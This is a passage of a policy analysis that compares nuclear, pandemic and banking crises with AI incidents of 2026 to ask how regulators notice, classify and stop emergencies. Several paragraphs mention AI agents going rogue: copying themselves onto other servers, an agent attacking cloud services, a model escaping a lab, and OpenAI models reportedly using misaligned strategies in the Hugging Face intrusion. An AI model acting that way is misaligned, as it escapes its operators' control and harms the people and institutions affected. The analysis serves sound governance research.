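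Level 7 requires a release equivalent to at least several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of radioactive iodine (a terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays per second). The two official estimates in April put the release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels. NAIIC later put it at about 900,000, roughly a sixth of Chernobyl's. The accident had therefore probably reached level 7 by the middle of March, about four weeks before its rating was raised to that level.

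Some of this delay was unavoidable, because the highest levels depend on the size of the release and officials had few working instruments to measure it. NISA also rated the reactors separately until April, so three level 5 accidents at one site did not produce a higher rating. But France's nuclear safety authority, which had much less access to the plant, was already describing the accident as level 6 on 15 March. NISA's reluctance to talk about a meltdown may have made it slower to raise the rating, although this is hard to prove.

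The late rating probably did not delay the evacuations, because the law tied emergency measures to conditions at the plant and not to the scale. It did more damage to public understanding, because on 12 March the official rating placed Fukushima below Three Mile Island, a level 5 accident, while the government was telling everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. A severity scale for AI incidents would have the same weakness if its levels depended on total harm, which nobody can know on the first day.

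### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. The Swedes first suspected a leak at their own plant, then worked out from the wind and readings elsewhere that the material had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

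Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a crisis that led to international safety rules. The IAEA's members adopted the first of these, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. Voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before helped them act quickly. If radiation from an accident could cross a border and endanger another country, the Convention requires the state concerned to notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith". The state must then send details such as the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and radiation measurements. Each member names a contact point available at all hours. The Convention sets no penalty for a state that fails to report an accident.

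In 2011 Japan reported the accident to the IAEA on the first day, so the Convention avoided a repeat of Moscow's silence. The Convention was much less useful afterwards, because Japan could not pass on facts it did not have and the IAEA mainly relayed what Japan sent. By 15 March the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, was publicly asking Japan for better information. The Investigation Committee also judged that Japan had not informed other countries well enough. In April, TEPCO discharged contaminated water into the sea without first explaining the discharge to Japan's neighbours. The Investigation Committee thought this might have been legal but was likely to cause distrust.

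Other governments made their own assessments. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone. The same day, the head of the American nuclear regulator mistakenly said that a pool of used fuel at Unit 4 had lost its water. American experts had the skills to assess the danger but lacked reliable facts about the plant.

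In the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), Amano writes that the agency's role in emergencies has since expanded to include analysing an accident's possible consequences and setting out how the crisis might develop. This gives governments a second opinion, but the agency still needs data from the country concerned.

### The regulator since 2012

In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry. The authority's five commissioners make decisions independently of ministers. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. NAIIC had wanted parliament to make the final choice. It had also wanted a strict rule against officials returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

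The new authority has been willing to rule against the industry. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two and a half years. In 2024 it refused permission to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first time it had rejected such an application. An IAEA review team in 2016 praised the authority's independence but recommended better inspections.

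Other evidence suggests that the government can still influence the authority. In 2022 the authority's staff held unannounced meetings with economy ministry officials who wanted reactors to run for more than 60 years. The commissioners approved the necessary rule changes in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific finding justified the changes, and other commissioners complained of being rushed. The authority still depends on companies for data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant. The authority had learned of the problem from an outside tip.

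### Reactors and AI models

A nuclear regulator knows where every plant is and who runs it, because each needs a licence. Only a few hundred reactors operate worldwide, and a reactor can't be copied like software. Large AI developers are also few, and their data centres are hard to hide, so a government could supervise the training of the most capable models in a similar way. But the comparison no longer holds once a copy of a model is running on somebody else's servers. Evacuating the area around the servers would not contain it, and it would not release radiation like that which alerted Sweden to the Chernobyl accident.

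An AI incident might in one respect be easier to end than a nuclear accident. Fukushima's reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake, but their fuel still needed cooling for years. An AI model can do nothing more once every copy stops running, though finding all the copies may be difficult.

AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the IAEA's standard terms let countries interpret an incident quickly without arguing about definitions. Nuclear officials can also measure radiation. AI harms often lack clear boundaries. For example, a model might copy itself out of a laboratory and then do nothing obviously harmful.

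Conflicts of interest like NISA's could also arise in AI. The American AI centre is part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's institute is part of a ministry that tries to attract AI investment. Neither body licenses models, so companies have less reason to press them for lenient rules. But a minister who promotes the industry might still discourage them from publishing bad news.

The loss of the off-site centre may be the closest parallel. An AI regulator could lose its email, files and analysis tools in the first hours of a crisis if they ran on the same cloud service that a runaway agent was attacking. Its staff would then need to know which other sources of information were still working. During the Fukushima accident, NISA's staff did not know that TEPCO's video link was available.

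## Bank failures in 2008 and 2023

Before the 2008 crisis, financial supervisors misjudged the danger about as badly as NISA had misjudged the tsunami. But a central bank can create money and lend it within hours, even in a crisis it did not foresee. Governments used that power to stop the panic in the autumn of 2008, though only after it had done great damage. They then spent more than a decade planning for the next failure of a large bank. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had such a plan ready but chose not to use it.

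### What supervisors missed

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so even a healthy bank can fail if too many depositors and lenders want their money back at once. By 2008 other companies ran the same risk. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with $639 billion of assets, had to renew much of its borrowing every day. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on nearly $80 billion of complex mortgage securities, and it owed its customers cash as those securities lost value.

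The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised Lehman under a scheme that investment banks could leave at any time. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the scheme in September 2008 and said that voluntary regulation did not work. AIG's main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which specialised in savings banks. Its director, John Reich, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on its credit default swaps.

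### Why Lehman failed and AIG did not

American officials spent the weekend of 13 September looking for a buyer for Lehman. Barclays, a British bank, was interested, but British rules required its shareholders to vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades. The British authorities did not waive the vote, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. On Tuesday evening the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, agreed to lend AIG $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company.

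The Fed said it had legal reasons for rescuing AIG but not Lehman. In "unusual and exigent circumstances" it could lend to companies that were not banks, but only against adequate collateral. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, said that AIG could offer its valuable insurance businesses and that Lehman had too little. The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He calculates that Lehman probably had enough collateral, and he found no evidence that officials had checked. In his view, they let Lehman fail because they feared criticism for another bail-out, having helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March, and because they underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do, which they could see by Tuesday.

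The Inquiry Commission also thought that political worries had played a part, and concluded that the inconsistent treatment of failing companies had added to the panic. Investors could not tell which company the government would save next, so they withdrew money from all of them.

### The tools that stopped the panic

A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to a sound institution that nobody else will lend to, taking assets such as bonds as security. In 2008 the US government made such loans, issued guarantees, and supplied dollars to foreign central banks.

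| Measure in 2008 | Amount | Legal basis | New vote in Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed loan to AIG, 16 September | $85 billion at first | Emergency lending power of 1932 | No |
| Guarantee for money market funds, 19 September | $50 billion, standing behind more than $3 trillion of savings | Exchange Stabilization Fund of 1934 | No |
| Dollar swap lines | Limit of $247 billion on 18 September and $620 billion on 29 September; about $580 billion in use in December | Federal Reserve Act | No |
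| Guarantee of banks' new debt, 14 October | About $346 billion at its peak | Exception in a 1991 law on failing banks | No |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program, 3 October | $700 billion | New law | Yes |

European banks needed the swap lines because they had borrowed heavily in dollars, which their own central banks could not create. In a swap, the Fed gave the European Central Bank dollars and received euros of the same value, and both agreed to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The European Central Bank lent the dollars to banks in Europe and bore the loss if one of them did not repay. In mid-October 2008, the Fed removed the limit on how many dollars four central banks could get through swaps.

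Most of these measures took days or less because the legal authority already existed. The Fed needed only its own board's votes to lend to AIG. It had opened its first swap lines in December 2007, so in September 2008 it mainly had to raise the limits. The Treasury, by contrast, needed Congress to approve the $700 billion, which it requested on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected the bill nine days later, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October.

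Officials also had recent figures and knew their colleagues abroad. After Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, staff from the Fed and the SEC had worked inside the large investment banks and received daily reports on their cash. Central bank governors met in Basel every two months, and Bernanke and his British counterpart, Mervyn King, had worked in neighbouring offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. On 8 October six central banks cut interest rates together.

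Loans could not replace money that banks had lost, so the Treasury still needed the new law to buy shares in banks. Deciding quickly could also be expensive. On 30 September Ireland's government guaranteed almost all the debts of its main banks after a single night of talks. The banks' losses were far larger than ministers believed, and the rescue eventually cost about €64 billion.

### Plans for the next failure

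In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its decisions do not bind its members. In 2010 an older committee of supervisors agreed on the Basel III rules, which made banks finance more of their business with shareholders' money. The basic minimum rose from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%.

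The FSB's own main contribution was a 2011 international standard for resolution, which means managing a bank's failure so that its vital services continue and taxpayers don't pay. For the largest banks, the standard relies on bail-in, in which shareholders lose their investment and the authorities turn the bank's bonds into new shares. The former bondholders then own a bank with much less debt, which can reopen on Monday morning. Since 2015, the FSB's standards have also required these banks to issue enough bonds that can be converted in this way. A group of regulators from the main countries where each bank operates prepares its resolution plan.

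### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It had $209 billion of assets, many of them bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. Fed supervisors had noticed many of its weaknesses, and the bank had not resolved 31 of their warnings when it failed. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion. Together that was almost three-quarters of its deposits at the end of 2022. In 2008 customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, withdrew about $17 billion in the ten days before it failed.

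The Fed could have lent Silicon Valley Bank more, but the bank had not tested the borrowing procedure in the previous year and could not move enough collateral to the Fed in time. Regulators closed it on 10 March 2023.

American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, and more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit. The 1991 law on failing banks normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to choose the cheapest way to handle a failure, which could have left these customers with losses. The law allows an exception if the cheapest method would seriously endanger the economy. Two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board have to recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary decides after consulting the president. By Sunday evening, officials had used it to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley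 Bank and at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day. The Fed also offered other banks loans on generous terms, backed by $25 billion from the same 1934 fund.

Officials managed this with little advance planning. The Financial Stability Board found that Silicon Valley Bank had only recently come under American planning rules and that authorities had limited information for winding it up. The measures helped to prevent a general run, although First Republic, another regional bank, still failed on 1 May.

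### Credit Suisse and the unused plan

The Swiss authorities had much more time to prepare. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, started intensive crisis management for Credit Suisse in the summer of 2022. That October, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs from the bank in a day. FINMA worked with British and American authorities on a bail-in, valued the bank twice and drafted the legal order. On Saturday 18 March 2023 the foreign regulators received near-final documents. Under the plan, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times the normal requirement.

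On Sunday the government announced that UBS, the other large Swiss bank, would take over Credit Suisse instead. An emergency decree let the merger go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders, of the kind Barclays had needed in 2008. The Swiss central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in two new credit lines, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. Holders of about 16 billion francs of its AT1 bonds received nothing. They had bought the bonds knowing that they could lose everything in a crisis.

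The authorities doubted that the plan would restore confidence. They feared that imposing losses on bondholders, days after several American banks had failed, would spread panic, and they did not know whether customers would trust a repaired Credit Suisse. The plan also raised legal problems, because turning bonds into shares counts as a sale under US law and SEC staff expected difficulties with the required disclosures. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that winding up a global bank was legally possible but that "the economic damage would be considerable", as BusinessLIVE (2023) reported.

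Nobody can now show whether the Swiss authorities were right about the risk of a global crisis, but most of the people a Swiss expert group interviewed, including foreign officials, thought it much less serious than the authorities did. Thirteen large investors also told the Financial Stability Board that the market had expected a bail-in.

The Board concluded that its framework was sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative. The Board was judging its own standard, in consultation with the authorities that had handled the failures, so a harsher verdict would have been surprising. Its argument still has some force, because FINMA said it would have carried out the bail-in that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. Without that fallback, the government would have had to accept almost any terms from UBS. The preparation also helped the merger, since officials had already drafted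 the law on public credit that the government then brought in by decree.

But both options depended on that credit. A bail-in makes a bank solvent but doesn't give it cash to pay customers who withdraw their money on Monday. In March 2023, Switzerland had no permanent law for lending to a bank in resolution on the necessary scale. Credit Suisse had drawn 168 billion francs by the end of the month, according to finanzen.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026). The American authorities had a plan with little detail but strong standing powers, and they contained their crisis over a weekend. These cases suggest that ready money and authority matter more in the first days than a detailed written plan, although three or four bank failures are a small sample.

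Even a thorough plan is of limited use if the people who must carry it out expect it to make matters worse. FINMA had prepared only one method of resolution in detail, and had never prepared a forced sale of the whole bank. It now wants a legal basis for such a sale and for selling a bank in parts, according to Head Topics' *Finanzmarktaufsicht*. Ministers who distrusted the main plan would then have other prepared options.

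The plans worked better for a smaller bank. The Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 before the markets opened on Monday 13 March.

### The emergency decree in court

On 19 March, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off the AT1 bonds. The government had added Article 5a to its emergency ordinance at 8 p.m. that evening to authorise the write-off, according to finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*. About 3,000 bondholders appealed.

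On 1 October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court found the write-off unlawful and revoked FINMA's order. Its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after certain events, which had not occurred. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the state's help had provided cash, not capital. The judges also held that Article 5a was unconstitutional, partly because it violated property rights and went beyond the government's emergency powers. They have not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off itself.

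FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling in the meantime. So the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the court refused three investors access to confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS. The main appeal was still pending in late October, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), and the court had apparently not decided it by early December.

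Bondholders have also sued abroad. An American appeals court rejected their claim for about $370 million because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and had immunity, according to SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*. Japanese investors have started arbitration under an investment treaty.

Other challenges to the rescue have failed. The Supreme Court dismissed shareholders' claims for damages, and in one of these cases it accepted that the conditions for emergency law had existed in March 2023, as Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reported. In September 2026 the court also overturned a lower court's ruling and upheld the cancellation of senior bankers' bonuses. The bonus order was based on an article of the Banking Act that parliament had already passed as part of its "too big to fail" rules, whereas the bond write-off relied partly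 on a provision only hours old. If the Supreme Court agrees with the lower court about the bonds, the contrast between the two cases will be strong evidence for passing emergency laws before they are needed.

The Swiss measures got a full hearing, unlike the American export controls on Fable 5. But more than three and a half years after the decree, investors still did not know whether the write-off was legal.

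### What the rescues cost

The direct cost of the rescues was often lower than the headline figures. Commitments to AIG reached $182 billion, but the US Treasury eventually reported a profit of about $23 billion. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance says its guarantees caused no loss. American banks paid a special charge of about $16 billion to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors in 2023.

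These figures leave out moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses. After March 2023, a company with millions in an American bank could reasonably expect the government to protect its deposits if the bank failed. The rescues also made big banks bigger. JPMorgan bought most of First Republic, and UBS is now Switzerland's only big bank, so no Swiss rival of similar size could take it over if it failed.

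Parliaments had little say in the rescues at the time. In April 2023 the lower house of the Swiss parliament voted against the public guarantees, but the government had already committed the money with the consent of a six-member parliamentary delegation. American lawmakers responded to the 2008 crisis by removing some of the emergency tools officials had used. They barred the Treasury from using its 1934 fund, meant for stabilising the dollar, to guarantee money market funds again. They also stopped the Fed from lending to a single failing company, as it had done with AIG.

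Rich countries dominated both the rescue and the new rules. The Fed opened swap lines with 14 foreign central banks, none of them in Africa or a low-income country. The committee that wrote the Basel rules did not admit large emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India until 2009, and most countries still have no seat on it or on the Financial Stability Board.

### Why a central bank's tools have no clear counterpart in AI

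Money can stop a bank run because the run is driven partly by belief. Depositors rush to withdraw when they expect others to do the same, and they have less reason to rush once they trust a guarantee. In 2008, the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds calmed savers without the Treasury having to pay any claims. A guarantee would not stop an AI agent that is copying itself to new servers, because somebody would still have to find the servers and switch them off.

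A central bank can also lend to a bank in trouble. To get the loan, the bank has to show what it owns and hand over collateral, so the central bank learns about its condition. An AI developer has less reason to report a runaway agent, because it can usually arrange for itself any help that a public body could offer. Even banks sometimes hide their problems, as Lehman did when it used an accounting device to conceal up to about $50 billion of assets and debt at the end of each quarter. But central banks also run the accounts through which banks pay each other, so they can see some trouble without asking. No public body has a comparable view of what AI agents are doing.

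Bank regulators can also close a company while keeping its services running. The FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and customers could use their money on Monday. No AI institute has the staff or the legal power to run a developer's models while the developer's managers are suspended. An order to stop a widely used model would cut off hospitals and businesses along with any attackers. Officials who foresee that may hesitate, as the Swiss authorities did over the bail-in.

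For AI regulators, the closest equivalent to a central bank's reserves might be a group of investigators whom one country could lend to another overnight. Swap lines worked because a dollar from New York was just as useful in Frankfurt. Borrowed investigators could do much less unless the AI developer gave them its logs.

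## Why institutions failed or held: the cases compared

Financial authorities acted faster in 2008 and 2023 than nuclear authorities did in 2011 or most health authorities did in 2020. The table below compares these cases with the AI cases of 2026. "Held" means public authorities did a task well enough and soon enough to be useful. "Unknown" means events did not test them or outsiders cannot tell how well they performed.

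| Case | Notice | Classify | Decide | Act | Inform the public | Answer for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Failed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Failed | Unknown |
| Medicare portal intrusion, 2026 | Failed | Failed | Unknown | Unknown | Held | Held |
| EU AI Office, July–December 2026 | Failed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| US restrictions on Fable 5, 2026 | Held | Unknown | Held | Held | Failed | Failed |
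| COVID-19, WHO | Held | Failed | Held | Failed | Failed | Held |
| COVID-19, most governments | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Held |
| Bank failures, 2008 | Failed | Failed | Held | Held | Failed | Held |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Held | Held | Held | Held | Unknown | Held |

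Some of these marks are close calls. WHO raised its highest alarm about eight days late, but most of its members responded much more slowly. American officials reacted to the run on Silicon Valley Bank within a day, but the bank had not resolved 31 of their earlier warnings. A mark of "held" for acting means only that officials acted in time, and they may still have chosen the wrong measure. The Security Council and the US–China channel are missing because no government has called on either during an AI emergency. The table-top exercises are missing because nobody had to carry out the players' decisions.

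Authorities acted in time in only four cases, the three bank cases and the Fable 5 case. In all four, officials could use most of their powers without waiting for a parliamentary vote, and the companies were within their reach. In the cases involving AI agents, the authorities found out too late. Health and nuclear authorities had early notice but then lost time.

Most of these cases are well known because something went badly wrong. Emergencies that officials handled quietly rarely lead to a public inquiry, so the table probably makes institutions look worse than they usually are.

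### Dependence on companies for facts

AI authorities learned most of what they knew from the developers. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its test. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about potentially harmful activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Newspapers reported that the activity had affected the US Commerce Department, among others. The American AI centre is part of that department, so the government's AI testers may have needed OpenAI to tell them about agents on their own department's websites.

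The developer also usually gives the first description of an event. In WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. He said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, so describing an AI as acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from the company. A regulator with no other source may repeat the company's description, along with any excuse it contains.

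COVID-19 and Fukushima support this explanation, since the WHO relied on China for information, and Japan's nuclear regulator relied on TEPCO. But the Japanese regulator also missed information it could have obtained. Banks know more about themselves than their supervisors do, yet the Fed rescued AIG in two days. In June 2026, American officials restricted Fable 5 based largely on what another company told them. Authorities that depend on companies learn of problems late and misjudge what they learn, but determined officials can still act.

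### Late classification, unclear responsibility and lack of skill

Late classification delayed the response at Fukushima and in the European exercises. It explains less of the delay during COVID-19, because many governments lost much more time after WHO's alarm than WHO had lost before it. In the Fable 5 case, officials acted quickly without a published standard, which is evidence against this explanation.

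The American guidance of October 2026 is meant to make classification easier. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. Unlike a cyberattack, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, it counts as instructed under the guidance. The definition is clear, but responders may need days to find out whether anyone planted an instruction. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An authority whose powers depended on this distinction might have had to wait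 for OpenAI to reach that conclusion before acting.

In several cases, nobody was clearly in charge. No public office had the job of matching OpenAI's reports with Hugging Face's, and Mengesha finds no agreed path for escalating an AI emergency across companies and governments. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an official British finding that some hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. But a clear mandate is not enough, as Fukushima showed, and it may not always be necessary. The Fed rescued AIG although it was not the company's main supervisor, and an independent researcher stopped WannaCry's spread by buying a domain name.

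Since the summer, several American bodies have taken on parts of this job. The White House's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for developers to report incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The next day, three other agencies published their voluntary practices. A developer dealing with an incident might now have to work out which of these bodies to contact.

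Officials can also have authority without technical skill, as Prime Minister Kan did during the Fukushima accident. WHO knew what countries should do but lacked the authority to make them do it, and most AI institutes would be in the same position. Central banks had both skill and authority, which probably explains much of their better record. The Commerce Department had authority over Fable 5, and its AI centre had the technical skill. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers did not share the officials' doubts about the safeguards, so having experts in the same department helps little if nobody acts on their findings.

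### Conflicts of interest and rivalry

Conflicts of interest seem to cause most of their harm before a crisis starts. Ties to the industry had weakened Japan's nuclear emergency plans, but once the tsunami struck, broken equipment and confused responsibilities mattered more. In the European exercises, ministers who had funded the developer were reluctant to act against it. The Trump administration also promoted American AI, but it cut off Anthropic's most advanced models within a day, so a government that supports an industry can still act against one company in it.

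Rivalry between states explains some of the international failures. Governments blocked exports of masks in 2020 and competed for vaccines. In RAND's exercise about a race to artificial general intelligence, some players favoured an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures, as Predd and colleagues report. But within five months of Chernobyl, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a convention for reporting nuclear accidents. Rivalry also did not cause the 84-day delay before Australia, an American ally, learned about the agent in its Medicare portal.

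Several explanations apply to most of the cases, and ten cases are too few to tell how much each contributed. Dependence on companies fits the AI agent cases best, because nobody can classify or stop an event before hearing about it. A better explanation for the older failures is that nobody had both the skill to understand the problem and the power to act.

### The arithmetic of declaring an emergency

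Officials rarely know on the first day whether a threat is real, but a simple rule can help them decide how sure they need to be before acting. Suppose an emergency response costs C whether or not the threat is real, and averts a loss of L if it is. If the probability of a real threat is p, the response averts a loss of p × L on average. It is worth the cost when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

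Suppose, for illustration, that shutting down a widely used model for a few days would cost $1 billion and an attack would cause $50 billion of damage. If the shutdown were certain to stop the attack, it would be worth its cost when the probability of an attack was above 1/50, or 2%. If it had only an even chance of stopping the attack, the threshold would be 4%.

If harm doubles every day, a three-day delay multiplies it by eight. Waiting can still make sense if officials use the time to find out whether the threat is real. Suppose that a real threat would have done $1 billion of harm so far, a shutdown costs $1 billion, and an investigation would settle the matter in three days. Waiting adds $7 billion of harm if the threat is real and saves $1 billion if it isn't. The expected harm and savings are equal when the threat has a 12.5% chance of being real, so officials should act immediately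 if they think the chance is higher. If the investigation took a week, the harm would grow 128-fold and the threshold would fall below 1%.

Officials who can expect blame for a false alarm will wait beyond the 2% threshold. At that threshold, 49 of every 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Society would break even, because the 50 shutdowns would cost $50 billion and the one necessary shutdown would avert $50 billion of damage. But the official in charge would have to explain 49 apparent mistakes. If a false alarm and a missed disaster would damage her career equally, she is better off waiting until the threat is more likely than not. Even if a missed disaster would hurt her four times as much, she should wait for a probability of 20%. In practice, the blame for a missed disaster is often milder than that, because she can say that the facts were unclear and everyone else waited too. WHO's experience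 with swine flu in 2009 gave its officials good reason to fear a false alarm.

The incentive can also work the other way. Anthropic and its customers bore most of the burden of the Fable 5 order. The officials who issued it bore very little, so they had little to lose by acting on weak evidence.

The rule has two weaknesses. It depends on an estimate of L, which nobody can measure on the first day. Someone who claims that an AI system could cause $10 trillion of damage can use the rule to justify a $1 billion shutdown even if the probability of that damage is only 0.01%. The rule also treats each alarm separately. Mengesha points out that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected. After several unnecessary shutdowns, companies and the public might ignore the next order, so C understates the harm of a false alarm.

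### Can a crisis produce better rules?

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues argued that a crisis may be the only realistic route to rapid progress on global rules for AI. In normal times, the United States and China put national advantage first, and companies hold most of the information. A rare and very visible disaster can change this, because leaders then face consequences for doing nothing and opponents find it harder to block a decision. The opportunity passes as attention moves on.

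The paper identifies four conditions that helped the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeed. The crisis harmed all the major economies, institutions for dealing with it already existed, experts understood the causes, and a few authorities could make decisions quickly. The WannaCry cyberattack met some of these conditions within Britain, which centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards. The attack led to few international rules because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 did enormous harm but did not meet the conditions, and the paper finds that it led to few lasting international institutions or procedures.

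The paper drew its conditions largely from the 2008 financial crisis, so the same crisis cannot also be used to test them. Four cases that were not among its case studies provide a rough check.

| Case | Similar harm to all major powers? | Existing institutions? | Clear causes? | Concentrated authority? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No | Yes | Partly | No | A treaty on notification within five months |
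| Fukushima, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | A new Japanese regulator, but no comparable treaty |
| Bank failures, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few new international rules |
| AI agent intrusions, 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Voluntary American practices, a planned Australian regulator and a US–China channel |

Chernobyl is the clearest counterexample, because it led to a treaty even though the harm was very uneven and no international authority could impose one. Wilkinson and colleagues mention it only briefly, and they credit the IAEA with providing a place to negotiate. The case therefore fits the condition about existing institutions better than the one about equal harm. The bank failures of 2023 met three conditions and led to little change, but the Financial Stability Board thought its existing rules were sound.

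The AI incidents of 2026 also led to new measures, although none of the incidents was a disaster. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" after the Hugging Face attack. Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and will set up an AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Hoefer writes that the White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents after one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Much of this is voluntary or unfinished, but it suggests that the four conditions may be more useful for predicting binding international rules than national ones.

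Critics can object that three cases are too few to support a general theory, especially since the researchers chose them to show different kinds of response. Other cases could give a different list. The paper mentions climate change as a global danger that has not produced adequate commitments.

A more serious objection is that some harm may be irreversible. Banks and economies eventually recovered from the 2008 financial crisis, but nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once it has been released. Estimates of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, yet by the paper's own account the pandemic led to little lasting governance. Mengesha argues against waiting for a disaster before creating the necessary institutions, because AI crises may leave less time to learn from mistakes. Wilkinson and colleagues partly agree. They call their approach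 second-best, say crises are not desirable, and want governments to prepare now.

Governments also write bad rules in a hurry. Examples from banking include Ireland's overnight bank guarantee and the Swiss emergency article that a court later found unconstitutional. Within one week in November 2026, California and members of Congress put forward three proposals involving emergency AI powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes their undefined triggers and weak oversight, though none of the proposals had become law by then. Wilkinson and colleagues propose drafting treaties before a crisis, which would at least give officials time to find mistakes.

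### Are general emergency bodies enough?

The case against creating a special AI body is that the public would probably experience an AI crisis as a blackout, a hospital without computers or an outbreak of disease, and governments already have bodies to handle all of these. Those bodies have staff on duty at night, legal powers and years of practice. A new AI body would have to build these from nothing, and might argue with the existing ones about who was in charge.

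An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November 2026 supports this view. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and that the government had put a "well-rehearsed plan" into action, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The department took some online services down as a precaution, and the government said regular pension and welfare payments were unaffected.

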